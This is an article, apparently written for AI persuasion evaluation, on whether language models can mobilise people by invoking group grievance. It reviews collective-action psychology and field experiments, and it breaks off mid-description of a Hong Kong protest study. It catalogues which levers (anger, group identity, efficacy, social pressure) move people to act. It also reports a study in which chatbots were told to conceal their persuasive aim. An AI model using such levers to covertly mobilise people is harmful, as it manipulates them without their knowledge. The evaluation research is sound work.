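# Evaluating whether language models can mobilise people by invoking group grievance

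## What is the difference between changing minds and moving people to act?

A persuasion evaluation is an experiment that measures how much contact with a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) changes what people think or do, compared with a control group. Researchers run these experiments because a persuasive system that can talk with millions of people at once might sway public opinion or elections. Most experiments measure opinions by asking participants to rate a policy before and after they discuss it with the model.

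Political movements need people to turn up as well as approve of them. Organisers have long brought people out by telling them that someone is wronging their group and that together they can stop it. This raises the question of whether persuasion evaluations should also measure how well a language model can mobilise people this way.

### Terms

A nurse may believe her hospital is short of staff, favour a strike over it, tell a colleague she will be on the picket line, and then stay at home. Her belief is what she accepts as true, her attitude is her stance on the strike, her intention is what she plans to do, and her behaviour is what she does. A questionnaire can record the first three, but researchers have to observe behaviour or find a trace of it, such as a signature.

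*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the experimental literature, defines persuasion as any deliberate attempt to change a person's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour in a chosen direction. Talking the nurse into joining the picket line would qualify, so a persuasion evaluation can cover actions as well as opinions. Most experiments record only attitude change, a shift in someone's stated opinion, usually on a rating scale.

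Mobilisation means getting people to act for a cause, including people who already agreed with it. Some researchers use the word more loosely, for any effect on what people intend or do, including buying a product. Scholars of social movements divide an organiser's work into "consensus mobilisation", in which people come to share a view of the problem, and "action mobilisation", in which they come to take part (summarised in Pera and Aiello, 2025, *Extracting Participation in Collective Action from Social Media*). Action mobilisation has four steps. People must sympathise with the cause, hear about the event, become willing to go, and overcome any obstacles to going. An ordinary opinion survey covers the first step, sympathy.

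The standard psychological definition of collective action, from Wright, Taylor and Moghaddam in 1990, covers any effort to improve the conditions of one's own group, regardless of how many people take part or whether it succeeds, so one person signing a petition can count. Pera and Aiello object that this excludes people who act for a group they do not belong to. The objection seems right, since a man who marched for women's suffrage was surely taking part in the same collective action as the women beside him. A better definition is action taken to improve the position of a group, whether by one person or many.

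Such action can follow a society's accepted rules, as a petition or a lawful march does, or break them. *The social psychology of protest* (van Stekelenburg and Klandermans, 2013) calls these normative and non-normative action. Non-normative action ranges from peaceful sit-ins to bombings.

Group grievance is the belief that one's group is being treated unfairly, usually by an identifiable other party. A woman who thinks her employer underpays her has a personal grievance, but if she thinks it underpays its female employees, she has a group grievance, even if she is content with her own salary.

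### How a persuasion experiment works

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with a standard design, except that they recorded actions as well as opinions. They recruited 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom and matched each with a real petition, on subjects ranging from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs. Before any conversation, participants rated their support for the petition and for the organisation behind it on a seven-point scale.

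Software then randomly assigned about a fifth of the participants to a control group and the rest to treatment groups. Random assignment lets an experimenter draw conclusions about causes. People who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot probably differ from people who don't, at least in their interest in politics. Assigning people at random makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference between them must come from the treatment or from chance, and chance differences tend to be smaller in large groups.

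In the treatment groups, a language model tried to persuade the participant to sign a petition and was instructed not to reveal this aim. The control group also chatted with a model, but about topics such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. This let the researchers separate the effect of the persuasion from the effect of spending several minutes with a chatbot. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average. Afterwards, everyone rated the petition again and could sign it by entering a name and an email address. The researchers counted a signature only when someone finished every step, and at the end they told participants what the study had been about.

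Such an experiment measures a treatment effect, the difference in outcome between people randomly given the treatment and people in the control group. For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers state it in percentage points. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues that used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. In it, 24.4% of people who had read nothing agreed with the thesis of a propaganda article, compared with 43.5% of people who had read an article on that thesis by GPT-3. The treatment effect was 19.1 percentage points.

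Ratings are harder to compare because a point on one scale may not be equivalent to a point on another. Researchers therefore often divide the change by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's ratings spread. In Hackenburg and colleagues' second experiment, the conversations raised support for the petitions by 0.15 standard deviations. If the standard deviation were two points (an invented figure), that would be a rise of 0.3 points on the seven-point scale.

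The control group already supplies a comparison, so the main reason to ask for a rating beforehand is precision. People start with very different opinions, and subtracting each person's first rating from their second removes much of that variation. The control group is still necessary because ratings can drift when people answer the same question twice.

This design is weaker if more people quit one group than another, because the groups are then no longer alike. Careful researchers therefore report how many people dropped out after assignment, which was 4.0% and 2.9% in these two experiments. Follow-ups weeks later are rare, according to Noels and colleagues, so most published effects were measured minutes after a conversation. Some researchers simply ask people how convincing they found a message. People can admire an argument without changing their opinion, so these ratings are poor evidence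 even of attitude change.

### Agreement without action

Most experiments stop at opinions, which matters because action does not reliably follow from them. Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans write that "grievances abound while protest does not". *Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter on how people join social movements, reports a study of the Dutch peace movement that Klandermans and Oegema published in 1987. Of the people they surveyed, 74% opposed the stationing of cruise missiles in the Netherlands, but 4% went to a large demonstration against it.

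The same chapter has figures on why people who agree with a cause don't take part. After the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, residents formed an organisation, but only 13% of those who agreed with its goals took part in its activities. When researchers asked the rest why, the most common reason, at 26%, was that they had not known the organisation existed. Another 18% cited family and personal preoccupations, and 8% said nobody had invited them. Only 4% denied that the problem was serious. People may make their reasons for doing nothing sound a little better than they were, but if these answers are even roughly right, a better argument about nuclear safety would have brought in very few of the absentees, while an invitation might have brought in more.

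Asking people whether they would protest is only a limited guide to whether they will. *A two-stage model for a two-stage process* (Beyerlein and Hipp, 2006) used a 1996 survey that asked 1,332 Americans whether they would join a march or demonstration against a government action they strongly opposed. Of those who said they definitely would, 23% had protested against the government in the previous five years, compared with 13% of those who said they probably would. The survey measured current willingness and past protest, so these percentages are not follow-through rates, and some willing people may have encountered nothing in those five years that they opposed strongly enough. Still, almost nobody who was unwilling had protested, and neither had most of the willing, which suggests that willingness is close to necessary for protest but far from sufficient.

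A recent case points the same way, more loosely. Support among Americans for the war that the United States began against Iran in February 2026 had fallen to 36% by May, yet anti-war protest stayed muted, as Rojas (2026), in *How anti-war movements rise, fade, and endure*, observed. His explanation is that people hesitate to criticise even unpopular wars. (Not supporting a war is also a weaker thing than opposing it, so some of the missing protesters may never have been candidates.)

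People can also be moved to act without any argument about the issues. In a field experiment on several hundred thousand people, Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008), in *Social Pressure And Voter Turnout*, sent mailings to registered voters. One version listed the recipient's voting record alongside the neighbours' and promised an updated list after the election. It raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points through the threat of embarrassment, and there is no reason to expect that a survey of opinions on the candidates would have detected this effect.

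Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar division with language models. The conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who had not supported the petition, and behaviour mostly among people who already had. Across versions of the model, the effect on attitudes was uncorrelated with the effect on behaviour.

### Two campaigns

An invented example shows how much an opinion survey can miss. In a population of 1,000,000, 300,000 people sympathise with a cause and 1% of them, or 3,000 people, act for it. Campaign A wins over 30,000 new sympathisers, who act at the same rate. Campaign B changes nobody's opinion but raises the share of sympathisers who act from 1% to 3%.

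| | Before | After campaign A | After campaign B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathisers | 300,000 | 330,000 | 300,000 |
| Share of sympathisers who act | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Participants | 3,000 | 3,300 | 9,000 |
| Participants added | | 300 | 6,000 |
| Change in an opinion survey | | +3 points | 0 |

Measured by the opinion survey, A was a modest success and B had no effect. But B's effect on street turnout was twenty times as large as A's. To match it by changing minds alone, A would have to win over 600,000 of the 700,000 people who did not already sympathise.

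The example depends on action being rare. If 20% of sympathisers act, A's 30,000 converts add 6,000 participants, the same number as B. Above that rate, A adds more. For example, if 60% of sympathisers vote, A adds 18,000 votes, while a two-point rise in the voting rate adds 6,000. Attitude change may therefore be a reasonable thing to measure for someone worried about elections. It is less suitable for demonstrations, strikes and sabotage, which fewer sympathisers join. In the Dutch study, about one in eighteen opponents of the missiles went to the demonstration, a rate well below 20%, so B would add more participants.

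The estimate for A also assumes, in A's favour, that new converts act at the same rate as people who have held the view for years. New converts may well be less committed, and if they act at a lower rate, A adds fewer than 300.

### Grievance as ordinary politics

Mobilisation is not sinister in itself. Suffrage campaigners told women that the law wronged them as women and that they could change it together. Trade unions have always told workers much the same. The bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, which began in 1955, became the first mass protest of the American civil rights movement because local clergy turned their churches over to it, according to *Micromobilization*. Church finance committees collected money for the movement, ministers preached on the congregation's political duties, and regular church meetings became mass meetings where people joined committees and heard news that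 local radio and television would not broadcast. Many of these churchgoers presumably already believed that segregation was unjust.

Violent movements also recruit by naming a group, describing a wrong and the people responsible for it, and promising that joint action will work. Whether mobilisation is legitimate or dangerous depends, among other things, on what the organiser asks people to do and whether the story is true. An experiment that only counted how many people a model could mobilise would therefore not distinguish union organising from militia recruitment.

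## Why do people act on a group's grievance?

Union organisers and militia recruiters both appeal to three beliefs, which psychologists call group identification, perceived injustice and group efficacy. Group identification is how strongly a person sees herself as a member of a group. Perceived injustice is the judgement that the group is treated unfairly, and the anger that goes with it. Group efficacy is the belief that the group can achieve its aim by acting together.

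Researchers long treated these as competing explanations of protest. Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008), in *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action*, pooled 182 effects from earlier studies and combined the explanations in one model, which most later work builds on or disputes. Each effect is a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two things rise and fall together. By a common rule of thumb, .10 is small, .30 is medium and .50 is large. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one thing that is associated with variation in the other, so a medium correlation leaves about nine tenths of the variation unexplained.

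### Relative deprivation

Historians of unrest have found only a weak link between hardship and protest. A classic 1949 study of American soldiers by Stouffer and colleagues suggests why. Military police were promoted more slowly than men in the air corps, yet they were more satisfied. They did not compare themselves with airmen, so the airmen's faster promotions did not bother them.

People experience relative deprivation when they judge that they are worse off than some relevant standard and resent it. The standard may be another group, or their own group at another time. According to relative deprivation theory, a grievance leads to protest only if people compare their group with the standard, find that it falls short, conclude that the shortfall is unfair, blame someone for it and become angry. The process can stop at any step. For example, many people know that their profession earns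 less than another and are not bothered by it.

It also matters whether people feel deprived as individuals or as a group. A personal grievance may lead someone to ask for a rise or look for another job, while a group grievance gives them a reason to act collectively. In *Mobilising IDEAS in the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Lalot, Marinthe and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,536 people in Scotland, Wales and Kent in October 2020 about opposing the British government's pandemic policies. Respondents had stronger intentions to act if they felt that people in the country were losing out collectively, but a sense of personal loss was not associated with their intentions. National identification had mixed effects, perhaps because respondents would be opposing the government of the same group they thought was suffering. The survey measured only intentions to act.

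Anger seems to matter more than the judgement that something is unfair. In van Zomeren and colleagues' synthesis, felt injustice, such as anger or resentment on the group's behalf, correlated with collective action at .49, compared with .34 for perceived unfairness. The difference remained when they controlled for participants' age and the type of study. A message that convinces people of an injustice without angering them may therefore mobilise fewer people than one that does both.

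### Efficacy and identity

In the 1970s, sociologists objected that inequality exists in almost every society, so grievances are too common to explain something as rare as protest. They thought protest depended on whether people had the money, organisation and contacts to mount one. Similarly, psychologists concluded that individuals act when they expect action to work. Their questionnaires measure this expectation, called group efficacy, with statements such as "together we can change" the problem.

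More efficacy may not always lead to more action, though. Someone who is certain that her side will win may stay at home because she expects it to win without her. Folger, a theorist of relative deprivation, argued in the 1980s that too much faith in success can also distract people from the injustice. An organiser presumably wants the audience to think that the cause can succeed but that success is not assured.

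Social identity theory, which Tajfel and Turner developed in the 1970s, holds that people want to think well of the groups they belong to. Members of a low-status group may leave it if they can. If they cannot, and they come to see the group's position as undeserved and changeable, they tend to identify with it more strongly and to compete on its behalf.

Some identities are more strongly linked to collective action than others. Being a woman is a social identity, while being a feminist is a politicised one, because it includes the idea of a power struggle that the wider society has to settle. In van Zomeren and colleagues' synthesis, politicised identities correlated with collective action at .43, compared with .34 for other group identities. Stürmer and Simon (2004), in *Collective action*, explain the difference by an "inner obligation". People with a politicised identity act not only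 for the rewards they expect, but also because not acting would be inconsistent with how they see themselves.

### The social identity model of collective action

According to SIMCA, a model by van Zomeren and colleagues, identifying with a group directly makes a person more likely to act for it. It also makes her more likely to notice and resent unfair treatment of the group, and more likely to feel that the group is strong. Resentment and confidence each make her more likely to act.

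Taken separately, the three beliefs correlated with collective action about equally, at .38 for identity, .35 for injustice and .34 for efficacy. Larger differences appeared when the researchers separated sudden grievances, such as a new tax or a rise in tuition fees, from long-standing ones, such as discrimination against women. Injustice correlated with action at .41 for sudden grievances and .28 for long-standing ones, and efficacy at .39 and .25. Identity was equally strong for both, at .40 and .39. Their explanation is that people get used to an old disadvantage, or find ways of living with it, while a new one still has the power to anger them. (The sudden grievances often belonged to occupational groups such as students and farmers, so the type of group may account for some of this.)

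In 2021 Agostini and van Zomeren, in *Toward a comprehensive and potentially cross-cultural model*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with 1,235 effects from 403 samples and 123,707 people. They also tested the indirect routes from identity to collective action. When identity was the only predictor, its path to action was .42, meaning that action rose on average by .42 of a unit for each unit of identity. When they added injustice and efficacy, the path fell to .14. The route from identity through injustice was .140, and the route through efficacy was .085. These figures do not sum to .42, so they are not shares of it, but the large fall is what one would expect if identity moved people mostly by making them angrier and more confident.

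We would also expect this result if anger and confidence came first. If angry, confident people tended both to join groups and to go on marches, identity would correlate with marching, and the correlation would shrink after controlling for anger and confidence, as it did here.

### The opposite order

Thomas, Mavor and McGarty (2012), in *Social Identities Facilitate and Encapsulate Action-Relevant Constructs*, argue for the second explanation. In their EMSICA model, someone hears about an injustice, is outraged, and believes that like-minded people could end it. These reactions lead her to see those people as "us", and this new identity leads her to act.

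They tested both orderings on 305 people in Australia, a mix of members of the public, psychology students and others at a university. Participants read about Water for Life, a United Nations campaign to halve the number of people without safe drinking water, and ticked a box to say whether they supported its aims. They then answered questions about how far they identified with the campaign's supporters, how outraged they were, whether they thought the supporters could succeed (efficacy), and what they intended to do. Both models fitted the answers well, and in both the path from efficacy to intended action was small.

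Thomas and colleagues accept that a survey that asks everything at once was unlikely to separate the two orderings, so they rely on experiments for the direction of cause. In an experiment by Thomas and McGarty, participants who learned before a group discussion that outrage was a fitting response identified more with the group afterwards. Van Zomeren, Leach and Spears found that raising people's sense of group efficacy also raised their identification. Thomas and colleagues conclude that influence runs both ways, which seems the most plausible view. Van Zomeren and colleagues had already allowed in 2008 that a shared sense of injustice might strengthen identification. In *MOBILISE*, a later attempt to integrate the field, people also form a group consciousness as their grievances become shared.

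Whether group identity or shared anger comes first affects whom a persuasive system could mobilise. If identity has to come first, the system can mobilise only people who already feel they belong to a suitable group, by telling them that the group is under attack. If shared anger can create a group, the system could start with strangers who have only their reaction to a story in common.

In protests organised online, people who identify more strongly with the group seem to take part more. *Social identification and collective action participation in the internet age* (Akfırat, Uysal, Bayrak and colleagues, 2021) pooled 46 studies, with 18,242 participants in total, of digitally organised action such as the Gezi Park protests in Turkey and the Yellow Vests in France. It found an average correlation of .48 between identification and taking part. Bennett and Segerberg, who study digital politics,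 have argued that such protests do not need a shared identity, because people join for personal reasons and through their own contacts. The result is hard to reconcile with this argument, which implies only a weak correlation.

The correlation was .55 for groups that had emerged with the action itself, such as the Gezi protesters, and .34 for groups that existed beforehand, such as political parties and ethnic groups. EMSICA would predict this difference, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because asking people during or just after a protest how far they see themselves as protesters is not very different from asking whether they protested. Akfırat and colleagues also point out that people may have turned out because their party asked them to, and acquired the new identity in the crowd.

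They also cite a study by Adam-Troian and colleagues that is more informative about timing. In the United States, increases in online use of words such as "we" and "us" predicted more protests and more participants in the following week. Protests did not predict later increases in these words. This is evidence against the idea that a sense of "us" comes only from protesting, but it does not establish that such a sense causes protests, since outrage in the news could have led first to the talk and then to the protests.

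### Acting on principle

None of this explains very well why a man would march for women's suffrage. In *On conviction's collective consequences*, Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2012) therefore added moral conviction to their model. A moral conviction is an attitude a person holds as an absolute, so compromising on it feels wrong. Someone who holds one may act for a group they don't belong to.

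In the 2012 version, morality comes before identity. Agostini and van Zomeren later put the two side by side in their dual chamber model. Either can lead a person to act directly, or indirectly by making her angrier about an injustice or more confident of ending it.

There is little evidence that the dual chamber model is better than its predecessor. Both explain about 27% of the variation in collective action, and of four standard measures of fit, two favour the dual chamber model and two favour the earlier one. They differ on the role of identity. With morality included, the path from identity to action starts at .27 and falls only to .24 when injustice and efficacy are added, whereas without morality it falls from .42 to .14. In the 2008 data it fell from .34 to .21. The claim that identity works mainly through anger and confidence therefore depends a good deal on which other beliefs are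 in the model. The evidence that identity, injustice, efficacy and morality all correlate with action is much stronger than the evidence for any particular set of paths between them.

Sharing an opinion may also be a weak predictor of whether people will act on behalf of another group. *Identifying with political actions plays a greater role in predicting collective action intention among the advantaged* covers three surveys of people in advantaged groups. Two of them, which asked 136 German men about sexism and 184 white British people about racism, compared different ways of identifying with a cause. Identifying with others who stand in solidarity with the cause correlated with intentions to act at .71 among the German men and .50 among the British respondents. Identifying with people who hold the same opinion correlated at only .34 and .18. Some of the difference may come from the questions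 themselves, since saying that you feel at one with a movement is close to saying that you intend to act. Still, a measure of attitude change would record whether a person agreed with the cause but not whether they had come to feel part of it.

### From intention to behaviour

Most of these studies asked people whether they would sign, march or strike, or whether they supported others who did, but did not observe anyone acting. Agostini and van Zomeren compared such studies with those that measured behaviour.

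| Belief | Correlation with intentions | Correlation with behaviour | Variation in intentions explained | Variation in behaviour explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group identification | .43 | .30 | 18% | 9% |
| Perceived injustice | .39 | .25 | 15% | 6% |
| Group efficacy | .40 | .24 | 16% | 6% |

All three beliefs explain at most half as much of the variation in behaviour as in intentions. Morality, by contrast, correlates at about .36 with both intentions and behaviour, though the figure for behaviour is based on only ten effects. Identity, injustice and morality all correlate less strongly with violent than with non-violent action.

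Even the behaviour column mixes actions that researchers observed, such as signing a petition on the spot, with people's own reports of what they had done in the past. Those reports may be inaccurate or flattering. They also describe actions taken before the survey, so researchers measured the belief that supposedly led to the action after the action had happened. A woman who marched last year may feel closer to the movement today because she marched.

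Some of the gap, however, is arithmetical, because a graded belief cannot correlate very strongly with a yes-or-no action that few people take. In the Dutch survey about cruise missiles, 4% of respondents went to the demonstration. Suppose that anger about the missiles followed a bell curve and that exactly the angriest 4% had gone. Anger would then have fully determined who went, yet the correlation would still have been only about .44. A correlation of .25 is less weak when compared with that maximum. The studies in the synthesis cover many kinds of action, some of them common and easy, so this limit cannot account for the whole gap, but it does mean that the table is not proof that beliefs hardly affect who takes part.

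Studies that followed people over time, or tried to change their intentions, are a better guide to how intentions relate to behaviour. De Weerd and Klandermans found that Dutch farmers' intentions to join demonstrations and blockades were good predictors of whether they had done so two years later. But when Webb and Sheeran pooled experiments that had changed people's intentions on many subjects, they found that a large change in intention produced only a small change in behaviour. These findings are compatible because the farmers who say they will join a blockade may be the committed ones, who have tractors and neighbours who are going too. An experimenter who persuades a less committed farmer to say the same does not provide him with a tractor or with neighbours who are going.

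Like experimenters, people who run persuasion evaluations risk misjudging the effect on behaviour if they measure only intentions. Suppose a conversation with a language model raises people's sense of group efficacy by half a standard deviation (an invented figure), and the correlations in the table are entirely causal. Intentions would then rise by 0.20 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.12. An evaluator who measured only intentions and assumed that behaviour would rise by the same amount would overestimate the effect on behaviour by two thirds.

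An evaluator who measures intentions might also misjudge which message is most dangerous. The three beliefs are about equally linked to intentions, but identity is somewhat more strongly linked to behaviour, although the margins of error overlap. A message that builds a sense of belonging could therefore score no higher on intentions than one that promises victory, yet lead more people to act. Van Zomeren and colleagues called for more behavioural measures in 2008 and praised an experiment that counted how many leaflets each participant took to give to others.

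### Do these beliefs cause action?

The invented example assumed that the correlations are causal, but the evidence for causation is the weakest part of this literature. Most of the data come from surveys that people filled in once. The 2021 synthesis included hundreds of effects, but Agostini and van Zomeren judged that only six for identity, seven for efficacy, eight for morality and nine for injustice could be read as causal.

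Van Zomeren and colleagues reasoned that if action also strengthened the beliefs, surveys would pick up influence in both directions, and so should produce larger correlations than studies that isolate the effect of belief on action. The survey correlations were not clearly larger. Injustice correlated with action at .37 in the causal studies and .36 in the rest, and efficacy at .36 in both. Identity correlated with action at .30 in the causal studies and .41 in the rest, a difference that could have been chance. The researchers concluded that any reverse influence must be modest.

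In the 2021 figures, the causal studies gave similar results to the others for identity (.39 against .40) and efficacy (.40 against .37), but a lower result for injustice (.29 against .37). Because there were so few causal studies, the plausible range for identity runs from .21 to .54. The true figure could therefore be much lower or higher than in the other studies.

A deeper problem with the comparison is that experimental effects and survey correlations measure different things. The size of an experimental effect depends on the strength of the manipulation, so a vivid account of an injustice will produce a larger effect than a dull one. A survey correlation reflects how much people already differed, so a match between the two numbers may be a coincidence. Van Zomeren and colleagues also counted a study as causal if a belief predicted later action, but a belief can predict action without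 causing it. For example, people with activist friends may both feel more strongly about a cause and receive more invitations to march.

The effect of identity is especially hard to test. An experimenter cannot make someone a committed trade unionist in half an hour, so some experiments only remind people of a group they already belong to. A reminder may work quite differently from years of membership. In 2020, Thomas, Zubielevitch and colleagues wrote in *Testing the Social Identity Model of Collective Action Longitudinally* that nobody had yet tested SIMCA's causal assumptions by following the same people over time.

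Studies of parts of the model had done so, and one of them shows how beliefs can change to fit events. *If it matters for the group then it matters to me* followed activists who protested against the Iraq war. At the start, those who identified more strongly as activists had stronger intentions to protest, partly because they thought protest would work. The protests did not bring the troops home, and afterwards the strong identifiers attached less importance to influencing the government's decisions. If committed activists can redefine success in this way, their belief that protest works may partly result from their commitment, and a single survey would not show which came first.

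*Resistance in Repressive Contexts* (2021) observes that nearly all of this evidence also comes from places where protest is fairly safe. Only 29 of the 264 identity effects in the 2021 synthesis came from countries that its researchers classed as non-Western, and they classed Turkey and Hong Kong as Western. Selective publication is less of a worry than usual because the unpublished studies of identity had higher correlations (.50) than the published ones (.38).

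Anger, belonging and hope probably have some influence on whether people protest, and the few causal studies suggest that they do. But an organiser can use even a strong influence only if a message can change it. A lifelong sense of belonging, for example, might bring thousands of people onto the streets even though no leaflet or chatbot could create it. Experiments with messages are therefore a separate and more direct test of whether a message can mobilise people.

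## Can messages alone bring people to act for their group?

A leaflet meant to mobilise people must make them feel closer to their group, angrier on its behalf or more confident of success, and that change must then lead them to act. Researchers who have tested written messages have had mixed results in changing these feelings and poor results in getting people to act. Field experiments on voting have produced clearer effects on behaviour, but mostly by means other than argument.

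### Messages about identity

A sense of belonging seems hard to create with a few words. In *How Dare We?*, Loy, Bauer and Wullenkord recruited 307 people, most of them living in Germany, and presented climate protection demonstrations to them in either inclusive or exclusive language. The researchers expected inclusive language to strengthen participants' global identity, meaning their identification with and concern for people all over the world. It had no significant effect on that identity, on intentions to take part in activism or on support for climate policies, regardless of how strongly participants already identified with the climate movement. Participants with a stronger global identity intended to do more, as models of collective action predict.

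The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. If the researchers split the sample evenly, they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about a third of a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. A third of a standard deviation is roughly twice the shift in attitudes that Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots produced.

Wilkins (2018) tested a subtler cue in *Power to the Tweeple?*. In three experiments, participants read a blog post that asked them to act on behalf of a group they did not belong to. A banner advertisement beside the post was connected with that group, the participants' own group, a broader group that included both, or none of these. The banners affected which group participants thought the anonymous blogger belonged to, but had no consistent effect on mobilisation. Both cues are much weaker than real group membership.

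### Messages about efficacy

Confidence is easier to raise. In *Efficacy and Action*, Anspach and Draguljić (2025) note that Amnesty International uses motivational messages in 70% of its campaigns. Yet earlier experiments found that generic appeals to "you", the reader, did not make people feel more capable. Anspach and Draguljić suspected that a message about a particular group would work better.

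In March 2020, researchers recruited 685 Americans aged 18 to 30 for an experiment on plastic pollution, and 852 American women for another on school supplies for disadvantaged children. Participants read a message from an invented advocacy organisation or, in the control group, read nothing. Each message told the story of a successful campaign and ended with a call to action. One version emphasised what an individual could do, another what young people or women could do together, and another what the organisation could do.

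Participants then rated statements about group efficacy, and the researchers added the ratings into a score from 0 to 12. The message about the group raised the average score by 0.49 among young people (from 9.20) and by 0.84 among women (from 9.87). But the story about an individual also raised it, by about half a point in both experiments. Anspach and Draguljić suggest that people may have a general sense of whether something can be done, in which case it matters less whom the story is about.

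At the end, participants could sign a petition, ask for information about volunteering, or donate part of the dollar they had earned. They learned only afterwards that the organisations did not exist. In both experiments, people who felt more group efficacy had said they were more willing to sign a hypothetical petition, but they were not significantly more likely to sign when given one. Group efficacy was associated with actual behaviour in only one case. Among the women, each extra point on the efficacy scale was associated with a 2.8-point higher chance of donating.

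Other effects of the message seem to have cancelled this gain. A boost of 0.84 on the scale would raise the chance of donating by about 2.3 percentage points. But for reasons the efficacy scores did not capture, women who read the group message were 6.7 points less likely to donate. All the routes in the researchers' model add up to a net fall of about 4.6 points compared with women who had read nothing. The margin of error includes zero, but there is no sign that the message raised donations. Among the young people, all three messages reduced requests for information about volunteering by eight to ten points, not counting any effect through efficacy.

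Anspach and Draguljić suggest that a hopeful message that fails to convince leaves readers with a problem they had not been thinking about and a feeling that nobody can solve it. They could have tested this by giving some participants a description of the problem without the hopeful story, but their control group read nothing. The link between efficacy and donating is also uncertain, because the researchers randomly assigned only the messages and not how optimistic the women felt. Optimistic women may just be more generous.

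### Prior sympathy and trusted senders

Real campaigns usually write to likely sympathisers rather than random strangers. Anspach and Draguljić could not pick out sympathisers in their samples, so their experiments may understate what such messages achieve. They found a link between group efficacy and real behaviour only among women asked about education, which American women tend to care about. This fits the idea that people must already be interested, but the group, the issue and the organisation all differed between the two experiments, so any of these could explain why the link appeared in only one.

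In a study by Wilkins, participants chose whether to share a campaign on social media, then learned that sharing had either a big or a small impact on the campaign's goal. A week later, those who had shared it were doing more for other causes, but only if they were already active and believed that their contribution had counted. Participants chose for themselves whether to share, so the result does not prove that sharing caused the later activism.

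The sender can also matter. In two experiments on a campaign for fathers' rights, Wilkins found no difference between an appeal from an individual and one from an organisation. But women were less willing to act when the appeal came from an organisation known for hostility towards women than when it came from an unknown one. They doubted that the hostile organisation served women's interests, and it provoked more negative feelings in them. Its reputation did not have the same effect on men.

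*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports the largest test of a trusted sender, which ran on Facebook on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. About 60 million users saw a notice that encouraged them to vote, with a link for finding a polling place, an "I Voted" button, a count of the users who had pressed it, and the faces of up to six friends who had done so. Another 611,000 users saw the same notice without the faces, and 613,000 saw no notice.

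The researchers then checked 6.3 million users against public voting records. The notice with a few friends' faces raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, with a margin of error of about a third of a point. Turnout among people who saw the notice without faces was the same as among people who saw nothing, so the counter showing how many strangers had voted apparently made no difference.

Both notices included the link to polling places, so an easy next step was not enough by itself. That may be because most voters already know where to go. According to research that Gerber and colleagues cite, reforms that make voting itself easier, such as election-day registration or voting by post, seem to raise turnout, but by about three points or less. None of the message experiments varied how easy it was to act while keeping the appeal the same, so the value of an easy next step is plausible but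 largely untested here.

Much of the Facebook effect reached people through their friends. For each close friend who had seen the notice with faces, a user was 0.22 percentage points more likely to vote, whereas more distant friends made no detectable difference. Bond and colleagues, who identified close friends by how often two people interacted on the site, estimate that the notice brought out 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through close friends. The estimate for friends is only slightly larger than chance could have produced, so the exact ratio of indirect to direct votes is less certain than the general pattern.

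The experiment also shows that self-reports can overstate a message's effect on voting. The faces raised the share of users who pressed the "I Voted" button by 2.08 points, more than five times their effect on recorded votes. Pressing the button told users' friends that they had voted, and some people evidently wanted the credit without voting.

### Being watched

In the Michigan experiment on social pressure, Gerber and colleagues studied 180,002 households before a primary election in August 2006. They sent each of four mailings to about 20,000 households and sent nothing to the rest. All four mailings made the same appeal to civic duty but differed in how much they exposed the recipient to the judgement of others, so we can roughly estimate how much of the effect came from the appeal itself.

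| Mailing | Turnout | Treatment effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7% | |
| Appeal to civic duty | 31.5% | +1.8 |
| Appeal, plus notice that researchers were studying who voted | 32.2% | +2.5 |
| Appeal, plus the household's own voting record | 34.5% | +4.9 |
| Appeal, plus the records of the household and its neighbours | 37.8% | +8.1 |

The appeal alone had less than a quarter of the effect of the strongest mailing. The social-pressure mailing with the neighbours' records cost $1.93 per extra vote, compared with roughly $20 for a typical door-to-door campaign. But it lost goodwill, since many recipients rang the number on the letter and demanded to be taken off the list.

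The mailings pressed people to meet a standard that they and their neighbours already shared, since nearly all Americans accept that citizens ought to vote. Few political causes have such wide agreement. The mailings worked about equally well on people who voted often and people who voted rarely, which seems to count against the importance of prior sympathy, but even the rare voters had voted in the 2004 general election, because the researchers excluded everyone who had not.

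Publicity has the opposite effect where the neighbours disapprove. In *The Fear of Supporting Political Reform*, Paler, Marshall and Atallah (2018) interviewed 2,496 adults across Lebanon, where the constitution and custom divide political offices among religious communities. At the end of the interview, they invited each person to sign a petition to abolish this system. All the petitions had the same text, and everyone knew that party and religious leaders would see them. A random half of the participants received a "private" version, on which signatories gave only their age, religious community and electoral district. The rest received a "public" version, on which signatories also gave their name.

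In private, 70% of people signed the petition, but 50% signed when they had to give their name, so more than a quarter of those who would sign in private would not do so publicly. The drop was 14 percentage points among people who said they could easily go against the opinions of family, friends and neighbours, and 28 points among those who found it harder. Poorer and richer people supported the petition about equally in private, but public support was 25 points lower among poorer people and 17 points lower among richer people. Paler and colleagues point out that poorer people may depend more on benefits from the leaders whom the petition criticised.

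The experiment shows how much a message's effect on behaviour can depend on who will find out how people respond. It does not test persuasion, because the appeal never changed. An organiser who named supporters publicly might gain participants in a community that favoured the cause and lose them in one that did not, without changing anyone's mind.

### Expecting others to come

Organisers like to announce that thousands of people are coming, assuming that this will draw more people. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested this assumption in Hong Kong, where democrats marched every year on 1 July. A week before the 2016 march, the researchers asked students at a Hong Kong university whether they planned to go and what share of the other participants in the survey planned to, and paid them for accurate guesses. The true share was 17%. The day before the march,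 the researchers told a random two thirds of the students this figure. Two weeks after the march, they asked the students whether they had gone. In all, 1,234 students completed the three surveys.

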